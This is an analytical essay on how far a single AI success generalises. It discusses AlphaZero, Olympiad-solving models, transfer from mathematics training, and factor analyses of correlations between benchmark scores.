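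The commercial failure may partly reflect poor management, since there were allegations of overspending and mismanagement in Texas. Many doctors in India and Southeast Asia said the product saved them time. Its advice matched that of local doctors about 33% of the time in a Danish study and up to 96% of the time for some cancers elsewhere. But the advice came from one hospital's doctors, so these figures mostly measure how similarly doctors in different places treat cancer and don't help us judge the technology. Still, Watson's quiz victory was a poor guide to what it could do in a hospital, even though the quiz required far more knowledge than chess.

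### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Since nobody could write good rules of thumb for Go, AlphaGo learned from databases of games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind then removed most of what was specific to Go to make AlphaZero.

AlphaZero replaces the hand-written score with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a position, gives a probability to each possible move and predicts the result of the game. Training repeats the following cycle:

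1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it simulates many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. This search usually arrives at better move probabilities than the network's own.
2. At the end, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

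The first term is large when the network's prediction v is far from the actual result. The second is large when its move probabilities pₐ differ from the search's probabilities πₐ. The third discourages very large parameters.

The formula contains nothing about any particular game. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except one that depends on how many legal moves a game typically has. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match, examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It beat the champion shogi program by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

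AlphaZero's training method was far more general than any program it produced, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. The copy that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go at all, and no number of chess wins would have been evidence that it could.

A claim about a system's abilities depends on how developers trained that copy, while a claim about the method depends on how much of the design is specific to the task. AlphaGo Zero's success was no evidence that the program could do anything besides play Go, but it was decent evidence that similar training would work for chess. It was much weaker evidence that such training would work for planning or medicine, which often lack features that Go and chess share: the program knows the rules exactly, both players can see everything, and every game ends with a clear result.

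### AlphaProof and the Olympiad models of 2025

Mathematics written in Lean also has clear results, so AlphaZero's method could carry over to it. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines AlphaZero's learning algorithm with a language model. AlphaProof searches for a sequence of proof steps that Lean accepts and trains its language model on each proof it finds.

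To prepare AlphaProof for the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind used another model to translate about a million problems into Lean, and trained AlphaProof on millions of formal problems in the weeks before the contest. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. During the contest, AlphaProof kept training by proving variations of those problems, and took up to three days to solve some of them. It could not answer a question in ordinary English or plan anything.

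In a preview of the 2025 contest, Epoch AI (2025) recommended judging AlphaProof separately from general-purpose language models. It also described how AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of 2024, which only five contestants managed. The task was to prove that a function with one property also has another. People do this by first proving a series of general facts about such functions. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly in a long, tedious case analysis unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. Epoch AI thought most mathematicians would expect this approach to fail on more interesting problems. Even within mathematics, then, the success was weaker evidence of insight than the problem's difficulty suggested.

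In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, by contrast, the researchers Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown said that they had used general-purpose techniques for the 2025 Olympiad, and that the final push had taken three people about two months. Brown said that his earlier programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy had taken years and could each do only one thing. The team chose not to use Lean because people can reason informally about far more of the world than anyone can formalise.

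Wei said that progress on hard-to-verify tasks had excited them early on. If the same techniques work on such tasks in general, the Olympiad result is better evidence about open-ended work than AlphaProof's was. But an Olympiad proof is only moderately hard to verify. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each of its model's proofs, and they agreed on every one. One couldn't expect that much agreement from three people judging more open-ended work, such as a wedding plan.

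Google's model had somewhat less general preparation. According to DeepMind's description, quoted in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus and Davis, 2025), the company gave the model extra training on mathematical reasoning and proofs, access to a selected collection of good solutions, and general hints about how to approach Olympiad problems. The model still worked in ordinary language and belonged to the Gemini family, which people use for many other things, so it was much closer to a general system than AlphaProof.

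Outsiders could check the models' answers more easily than how the models had been trained. The Olympiad's officials supervised Google's model and graded its work. OpenAI ran its own test and hired its own graders, but it published the proofs, so anyone with the expertise could check them. Tao declined to comment on AI competition results whose methods had not been disclosed in advance. Neither company gave a technical account of its training, and Marcus and Davis concluded that there was little reason to believe the unknown techniques would work on other kinds of problem. They also thought OpenAI's model was not a standard language model, because its proofs read like a mathematician muttering through an informal talk. OpenAI's researchers instead attributed the style to not having worked much on readability.

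The best outside evidence came from Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, whose work Marcus and Davis mention in a late addition to their article. Huang and Yang used a multi-step procedure to get Gemini 2.5 Pro, an existing general-purpose model, to solve the same five problems, though they had to include specific hints for two of them. Their result suggests that a general model already had much of the necessary ability.

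Marcus and Davis were right that a company's word is weak evidence of how general its training is. They were much less accurate when they called the prediction of AI-based world-class mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy". AI solved its first Millennium problem about fourteen months later.

### Why training by reward favours checkable tasks

Even a company that wants a general system will find it easier to train on some tasks than on others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which training tries to maximise

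E[verify(y, y*)] − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

In this formula, y is the model's answer and y* is the correct one. In the simplest case, verify is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, so the first term is the model's average success rate. D_KL measures how far the trained model π_θ has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement.

The guide lists mathematics, programming, formal logic, factual questions and games as areas where a computer can check the results. AlphaZero's reward for winning comes from this kind of check.

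For open-ended work, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. If it overrates an answer, that answer earns a high reward, so training makes similar answers more common even if people would dislike them. Checkers can also fail, for example when an incorrect program passes its tests, but a good proof checker very rarely accepts an invalid proof.

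Having people judge the answers would take far too long. If training needs a million judgements and each takes ten minutes, one person would need about 83 years of full-time work to make them all, whereas computers can check a million short proofs quickly and in parallel.

Developers can give a model far more accurate feedback when it practices proving theorems than when it practices planning or choosing research questions. A language model that accepts any request may therefore still be much better prepared for the tasks whose results companies like to announce. Its success at mathematics would carry over to other work only if practice at checkable tasks also improves that work, which researchers can test.

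### Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other areas. Gains carried over more in models trained by reward than in models trained by imitation (copying worked solutions). But the models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

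The researchers started with one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model by rewarding correct final answers, and trained others to imitate solutions written by a larger model. The table gives percentage scores for the original model, the imitation-trained copy that did best at mathematics, and the copy trained by reward.

| | Original | Imitation | Reward |
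|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning problems | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tests that need little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Training by reward on mathematics alone improved the average score in every row. Training by imitation raised mathematics scores nearly as much, but it made the model worse at programming and far worse at tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and holding a conversation about a text.

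The size of the transfer depends heavily on the planning test. The reward copy's scores on the four middle rows average 51, not the 60 printed in the paper, which makes the average gain about 21 points. Two-thirds of that gain comes from planning. Both kinds of training raised the planning score by large and similar amounts, so the original model may have been failing partly for some trivial reason, such as giving its answers in the wrong form. Without planning, the average gain is 9.5 points, a little over a third of the 26-point gain in mathematics. The reward copy gained less than one point on following instructions.

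Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer in an index, which divides the average proportional gain in another area by the average proportional gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. This index can be very misleading. The second imitation copy scores 741 for the other reasoning tests, compared with 80 for the reward copy, although it got worse at both programming and medical questions. The score is this high because the copy's mathematics hardly improved and its planning score rose from a very low base.

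Imitation may do this damage because a model that copies worked solutions learns the other model's whole manner of writing, while a model trained by reward learns from its own attempts and changes mainly where a change earns more reward. The researchers compared each trained copy's wording with what the original model would probably have written, and found much larger differences after imitation. In response to a request for a resignation email, 158 words or word fragments had shifted after imitation, including many hesitations such as "Wait" and "Hmm", compared with 14 after training by reward.

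If training by reward changes a model so little, the transfer may come mostly from abilities the model had already learned from its original training text, rather than from new ones.

Answer format can distort such experiments. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested it on ordinary mathematics problems. Its score on one test rose from 13% to 65%, but the original model had scored so low largely because it did not put its answers in the expected format. An initial stage of imitation taught it the format and raised the score to 55%. The last 10 points, gained during training by reward, are a better estimate of the transfer. This transfer was also within mathematics, where one would most expect it.

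Huan and colleagues scored all their tests for accuracy, so none was open-ended in the way that planning a wedding or choosing a research question is. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to testing such tasks. It varied the requests that models practised on, from mathematics problems to ordinary chat, and separately varied whether the reward came from a checker or a reward model. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model and grew as the practice requests became more open-ended. With a checker, the gains soon levelled off whatever the model practised on.

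Transfer in the other direction was much better. Practising on chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as practising on mathematics with a checker. This makes sense if training mostly brings out what a model can already do, rather than teaching it mathematics. The result also means that a good mathematics score doesn't prove a model was specially prepared for mathematics.

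These results weaken the inference from a proof to open-ended ability, but they come from small models. The largest in either controlled comparison had 14 billion parameters, and *Where and What to Reward?* tested only single replies, without extended reasoning or long projects. Much larger models with far more training may transfer more, or they may transfer less if developers push mathematics so hard that the models reach a level in it that their other abilities do not support. For now, it is reasonable to expect substantial transfer from mathematics to other checkable reasoning and much less to open-ended work. Even that is more than researchers have found in people, in whom far transfer is close to zero.

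### Placing a new system

To judge where a new system lies between purpose-built and general, one can go through its construction in this order:

1. Find out what the system can take in and produce. If it accepts only chess positions or Lean statements, its success is no evidence that it can do anything else.
2. List what people built in for the task, such as hand-chosen features or a specialised search.
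3. Find out what the developers trained it on and what they rewarded, including any extra training shortly before the event.
4. Separate out help that people gave during the task.
5. Look for other tasks that the same copy has done without further training.
6. Where the developer has not disclosed something, leave the range of possible placements wide. A company's use of the word "general" should narrow it only slightly.

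The Claude model behind the Riemann proof does well on the first two points. It works in ordinary language and in Lean, and there is no sign that anyone built number theory into the program the way IBM's engineers built chess into Deep Blue. On the third point, Anthropic has strong reasons to train its models heavily on mathematics and programming, because answers in both can be checked, but the public does not know how much of this training the model had or whether any of it was aimed at number theory. On the fourth, Alpöge guided the work for weeks. On the fifth, outsiders cannot try the model.

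This puts the model much nearer the general end than AlphaProof, though its position is very uncertain. The proof is fairly good evidence that the model would be strong at other long technical problems whose results a program can check, especially with an expert guiding it, but only weak evidence about open-ended work.

Alpöge drew a much broader conclusion. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes his belief that the proof is part of "one dawn across science of something far greater". As a claim about the method, this is plausible for the parts of science where developers can build a fast and reliable check. For the rest, it depends on transfer that nobody has yet demonstrated in a controlled experiment. How far the proof supports him also depends on how the model was trained. The proof is weaker evidence about the rest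 of science if the model had months of special practice in number theory than if it had the same training as the Claude models that customers use.

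## How far test scores rise together across AI systems

Anthropic has not said how it trained the model behind the Riemann proof, but many other models have public scores on dozens of benchmarks. Researchers have used those scores to repeat Spearman's analysis with language models instead of schoolchildren. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the correlations are mostly higher than in people. But much of this correlation comes from comparing large, new models with small, old ones, so it helps much less in telling the best current models apart.

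### From a table of scores to a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They convert every score into standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average, so each column has a variance of 1 and k columns have a total variance of k. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Dividing its variance by k gives its share of the total variance.

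If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, the best weights are all equal and the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If eight benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.68, the first principal component explains (1 + 7 × 0.68)/8 = 72% of the variance. At a correlation of 0.3 the share is 39%, and at zero it is still 12.5%. The share also tends to be higher with fewer benchmarks. With only two, the first component explains at least half the variance even if the scores are uncorrelated, so a high percentage from four or five benchmarks is weaker evidence that scores rise together than it seems.

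Factor analysis, by contrast, leaves out whatever is specific to each test. In the example with eight benchmarks, a general factor would account for 68% of the variance, slightly less than the first component's 72%. Some papers instead give the first factor's share of the common variance, meaning the variance that all their factors explain together. This figure is usually higher, and readers can easily mistake it for the others.

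### The first results

The earliest studies describe models that are now obsolete. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and plain next-word prediction, accounted for 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at next-word prediction (−0.50), so this training may have improved one ability while weakening the other. However, the study had almost as many tasks as models, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly.

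Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, taken from a public repository in March 2024. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The test most closely related to that factor, with a loading of 0.96, covered statistics, algebra and econometrics, so in this sample a model's score on ordinary mathematics strongly predicted its general performance across the tests.

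The 12 tests covered a rather narrow range of abilities. Nine came from one benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal parts of a human intelligence test correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60, so narrowness probably doesn't explain the whole difference between AI systems and people. Test length explains some of the rest, because longer tests give more precise scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

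### Newer models

Later data show much the same pattern. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on about 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (These are rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, not the distances between their scores.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The last figure is the most useful for generalising from mathematics to other kinds of task. It is well above the usual human correlation, but some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

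Scores also rise together in larger tables. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounted for almost 70%. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a snapshot of a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Among the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

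Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what remains after the general component. That component explained only about half the variance in the dataset, which had many gaps that Epoch AI filled in from similar models. A much smaller second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models good at video and very hard mathematics. The five models at the computer-task end were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI.

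On the first component, a set of practice problems for a school mathematics contest had a weight of 0.28, among the highest. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, had 0.19, the lowest of the 12 weights that Epoch AI lists. This might mean that research-level mathematics, the kind needed for a feat like the Riemann proof, is a more specialised ability than contest mathematics. It might also just mean that few of the models could solve such problems, since a benchmark on which most models score near zero can't correlate strongly with anything.

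### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures most of the differences between models, a single number can summarise them. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt at this. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, few of which every model has taken, by using the models that two benchmarks have in common to work out which is harder. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of the index:

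predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. For a hypothetical benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 27% for a model at 140, 50% at 150 and 73% at 160. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) is at 150. The index estimates difficulty from how AI models perform, so it doesn't assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines.

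Epoch AI warns that the index may give a low value to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field, and that developers can inflate a model's result by training for particular benchmarks. The index also can't represent a model's strengths and weaknesses, because every model with the same C gets the same predictions.

Epoch AI also recalculates C using only the benchmarks in one field, to show some of what the single number leaves out. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 is better at mathematics than its overall level suggests. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude were above their general value in software and below it in mathematics. A model family's relative weakness in a field is evidently not permanent. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two of the newer models,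 the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point, and six months after that analysis Anthropic announced the Riemann proof.

### How pooling across years raises correlations

Most of these tables include models released years apart, and newer models are better at nearly everything. This can create a high correlation between two benchmarks that are unrelated among models of the same age. In this invented example, four models from 2023 and four from 2025 take a mathematics test and a planning test:

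| Model | Year | Mathematics | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 2023 | 25 | 35 |
| C | 2023 | 35 | 25 |
| D | 2023 | 35 | 35 |
| E | 2025 | 55 | 55 |
| F | 2025 | 55 | 65 |
| G | 2025 | 65 | 55 |
| H | 2025 | 65 | 65 |

Among the 2023 models, the correlation between mathematics and planning scores is zero. The two models that scored 35 in mathematics averaged 30 in planning, and so did the two that scored 25. The correlation is also zero among the 2025 models. But across all eight models it is 0.90, and the first component accounts for 95% of the variance, compared with 50% within each year.

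The correlation of 0.90 is real, so someone choosing between models A and H can safely infer from the mathematics scores that H is also better at planning. But G's higher mathematics score doesn't indicate whether it is better at planning than E. People usually face choices like the one between E and G, since they seldom consider using a model from two years ago.

Epoch AI makes the same point about its own correlations. Its data on one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any other benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Its data on another benchmark cover only models released since December 2024, so that ranking can more easily differ from those on other benchmarks.

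Researchers can reduce the problem by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing the differences between actual and predicted scores. Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.88 to 0.71. So in this small sample, models that scored higher than their release date predicted on one benchmark still usually did so on the others.

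Krakauer also compared models within shorter periods. On the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released between April and September 2024. He interprets the fall as a sign that developers had stopped using the same methods and begun to specialise. He may be right, but each period included only seven models. The first period was also twice as long, so differences in the models' ages could have had more effect on its result. After September 2024 the share fell further, to 64% on four benchmarks, but that figure is based on four models, too few to support any conclusion about the number of dimensions.

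Zhu's larger sample gives a similar estimate with a more realistic margin of error. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large. A few of the 96 entries were the same model set to reason for different lengths of time. With one entry for each of the 89 distinct models, the drop was 24.1 points.

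Zhu acknowledges that the adjustment removes real progress along with any distortion. Newer models are built with better methods and data. If those improvements make a model better at everything, they are part of what people mean by general ability, and an analysis that subtracts them will understate that ability.

### Model size

Age can't explain Ilić and Gignac's result as easily, because the middle half of the submission dates in the larger sample from which they chose their 591 models fell within about 100 days. But the models ranged in size from about 100 million parameters to more than 80 billion, and larger ones generally did better on the tests. The rank correlation between size and the general factor was 0.62.

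Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in AI benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size. Ordinary factor analysis doesn't account for size, because human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count. Scaling laws predict performance from size but ignore measurement error. Kearns combined the two in a structured capabilities model, in which size affects an AI system's capabilities, and those capabilities, plus some error, produce its scores. This model described the data more simply than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws did.

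According to Zhu's summary of Kearns's data, the average correlation between tests falls from 0.64 to 0.48 once the score expected from a model's size is subtracted. By coincidence, 0.48 is about the average for people. So when two models are the same size, the one that is better at one thing is somewhat more likely to be better at another, as is true of two people.

The factor can still be useful even if it is a proxy for size. If making a model larger improves it at everything, a high score is a sign that the model is large and will do well elsewhere. Kearns's result matters mainly for comparing models of similar size, and for deciding whether "general ability" explains anything beyond scale or is another name for it.

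### Why researchers count one factor, three or eight

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning, in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Other studies found one factor, but most of the apparent disagreement comes from different rules for counting factors.

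An eigenvalue is the variance of a component, on a scale where a single test has a variance of 1. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Even random numbers produce some eigenvalues that high, so parallel analysis, which is usually stricter, generates random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than the corresponding one in, say, 95% of them. In a set of six benchmarks and nine models from Krakauer, the second eigenvalue is 1.49 and parallel analysis requires 1.92, so the scores have two dimensions under the Kaiser rule but one under parallel analysis.

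Maimon and colleagues chose the number of factors using the Kaiser rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, a combination that favours a high count. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated, which divides any general factor among the eight. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate and found correlations between 0.22 and 0.51.

All eight factors reappeared when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, so they are not arbitrary. But some are weak. No task has a loading above 0.4 on either the instruction-following factor or the social and ethical judgement factor, so neither explains more than about 16% of the variance in any one task.

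Another way to count the dimensions is to hide some of the scores, predict them using one dimension, then two, and so on, and see when the predictions stop improving. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks as having effectively two dimensions, and uses this to fill in missing scores from a few known ones. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) predicted hidden scores much better with four dimensions than with one. But only 6% of its table was filled in, and repeated runs produced consistent dimensions only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last.

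| Source | Models | Tests | Dimensions | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Balance of fit and simplicity |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | Fit of several models |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
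| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |

Zhu shows that two reasonable methods can disagree on the same data. Four of the 12 benchmarks were economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a model to use software tools. Zhu wanted to know whether these measure something the academic benchmarks do not. They don't according to parallel analysis, which finds only one factor that includes the economic benchmarks along with the academic ones.

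Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be chance, at least with the linear methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the simple average predicted better than the three factors. The three factors also improved predictions for the academic benchmarks, so the improvement doesn't show that economic work needs a separate ability.

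These results are compatible because a second factor can be too small to pass parallel analysis and still improve predictions slightly. It is more useful to ask how much an extra factor improves predictions than how many factors there really are. On Zhu's data, the improvement is a few percentage points.

### The choice of tests and models

A correlation between benchmarks also depends on which benchmarks people have built, and these are not a random sample of the things one might want a machine to do. Most are short text questions that a program can mark, and none of these tables includes a task such as wedding planning. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* notes that nobody has yet checked whether its method works for fields such as speech and robotics.

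Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether the labels on benchmarks correspond to different abilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that were unreliable or on which nearly every model did equally well. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, scores on two reasoning benchmarks should agree more closely than scores on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

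In a comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared marking format predicted how similarly two benchmarks rank models about twice as well as a shared subject did. Benchmarks judged by another language model mostly formed a group of their own. This is weak evidence that checkable and open-ended tasks call on different abilities, because the judge may score some models' answers higher for reasons unrelated to ability.

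The general factor does not extend to everything benchmarks measure. Benchmarks of safe behaviour often correlated weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively. For example, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. A high score in mathematics is therefore no reason to expect every kind of good behaviour.

The correlations depend just as much on which models are tested. Nearly all of them have a similar design and learned from much of the same internet text, which may be partly why their scores rise together. The tables also include only language models, which developers generally want to be good at many things. Adding AlphaProof and Stockfish would lower the correlations, because each is outstanding at one task and can't attempt most of the others. The general factor therefore applies to a new AI system only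 if it is the same kind of system as those in the tables.

### What one high score predicts

If benchmarks in different categories correlate at 0.68 and scores roughly follow a bell curve, a model that scores two standard deviations above average on one benchmark can be expected to score about 1.4 standard deviations above average on another. It has a 97% chance of scoring above average on the second benchmark and a 19% chance of scoring two or more standard deviations above. A person who did equally well on one of two mental tests that correlate at 0.5 would have an 88% chance of scoring above average on the other. One high score is therefore better evidence of another among language models as a whole than among people.

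It is still much weaker evidence than a set of scores. At Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, a single benchmark explains 62% of the variance in another (0.79 squared). If all pairs correlate equally, the average of n benchmarks explains

n r² / (1 + (n − 1)r)

of the variance in one more. With eleven benchmarks that is 77%, which is just what Zhu found.

If the correlation between two benchmarks is 0.68 across all models, it falls to about 0.36 among models in the top tenth on the first benchmark, because their scores on it span a narrower range. This effect, called restriction of range, also lowers the correlation between chess ratings and intelligence among strong players. If two models are picked at random from the whole population, the one that does better on the first benchmark will also do better on the second about three times in four. If both models come from the top tenth, this will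 happen only about six times in ten.

In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place among 198 models on the index with a value of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the invented example above, one point would change a predicted score by at most 2.5 percentage points. Two models this close differ mostly in their particular strengths, which the index leaves out. Similarly, the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose profile is unlike any other in the table.

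All these predictions are about a model's position relative to other models, so a model could be the best of 198 at planning and still be worse at it than most people. The four-axis version of the index, from the end of August 2026, includes people as test-takers. Most people score almost perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly. The leading models ranked above even committees of experts on the science questions. On the abstract puzzles they probably ranked above the average person but below experts, though in four of the ten runs they ranked below the average person too.

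This suggests that the model behind the Riemann proof would beat most other language models on almost any ordinary text benchmark, which is unsurprising for a new model from a leading company. The correlations give little reason to think it is better than its closest rivals at tasks outside mathematics.

### Ability or the developers' resources

Epoch AI describes two ways scores on unrelated benchmarks could rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Companies with enough money and staff improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

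The way test scores rise together across AI systems can be compared to Olympic medals. Countries that win many medals in swimming also tend to win many in athletics, because rich, populous countries can afford to train athletes in both, not because swimming makes people better at the javelin. We couldn't infer from a country's swimming medals that it would do well in a sport it had never funded.

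The evidence points to a mixture of the contingent and deep worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as a small sign of the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on getting its models to write software and carry out tasks, and this did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need if every ability improved by itself. But Huan and colleagues found that rewarding a model for mathematics alone also improved its programming and science, so some of the improvement must have come from something shared. If making one model larger improves many abilities at once, that also supports the deep world.

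The difference between the deep and contingent worlds hardly matters for predicting scores on a popular benchmark, because developers will have worked on it either way, but it matters a great deal for tasks on which nobody has spent money. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should be good at those tasks too in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world the proof shows that Anthropic put a great deal of effort into mathematics, and the model could be mediocre at anything the company neglected.

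Epoch AI suggests using a benchmark that measures something unusual and that the models can't have seen, to find out whether scores on it still rise with scores on other benchmarks. But outsiders don't know what the models practised in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for the models.

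## Testing the successful system on near and distant tasks

Correlations between benchmarks do little to predict how a model will do on work that no benchmark covers. A more direct way to find out how far a success extends is to give the same system other tasks, starting with ones that closely resemble the famous one and moving gradually further away. Outsiders can't do this with the Claude model behind the Riemann proof because it is unreleased. The best substitute is evidence about other leading models from the second half of 2026, which shows what systems of this kind can do, though the unreleased model may differ slightly.

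### Building an ability profile

An ability profile describes one system's strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. To build one around a flagship task, an evaluator lists what the task required and what it did not. The Riemann proof required vast technical knowledge and extremely long reasoning. But mathematicians had stated the problem in 1859, and Lean could reject every mistake. Claude did not have to decide which question was worth asking or satisfy people who wanted different things.

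The evaluator then chooses tasks that share most, some or few of those features:

| Task | Technical knowledge | Someone else states the problem | Result is quick to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a famous conjecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physics calculation with a known answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programming task with tests | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Research work that a colleague delegates | Yes | Partly | Partly |
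| Designing a useful test of AI systems | Yes | No | No |
| Judging philosophical arguments | Some | Yes | No |
| Planning a wedding | Little | Partly | No |

The most informative comparisons change one feature of the task at a time. If a system proves theorems but plans a wedding badly, it might lack knowledge of caterers, misjudge what the couple want or lose track of the budget, and the failure alone doesn't show which of these is the cause. A task's difficulty can also be confused with its distance from the original task. A theorem-proving system that can't run a laboratory for a year may fail because the task is so long rather than because laboratory work is unlike mathematics.

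Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed a systematic version of this method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or understanding what other people think. They used the rubrics to rate questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models on those questions. A model's ability on a rubric is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

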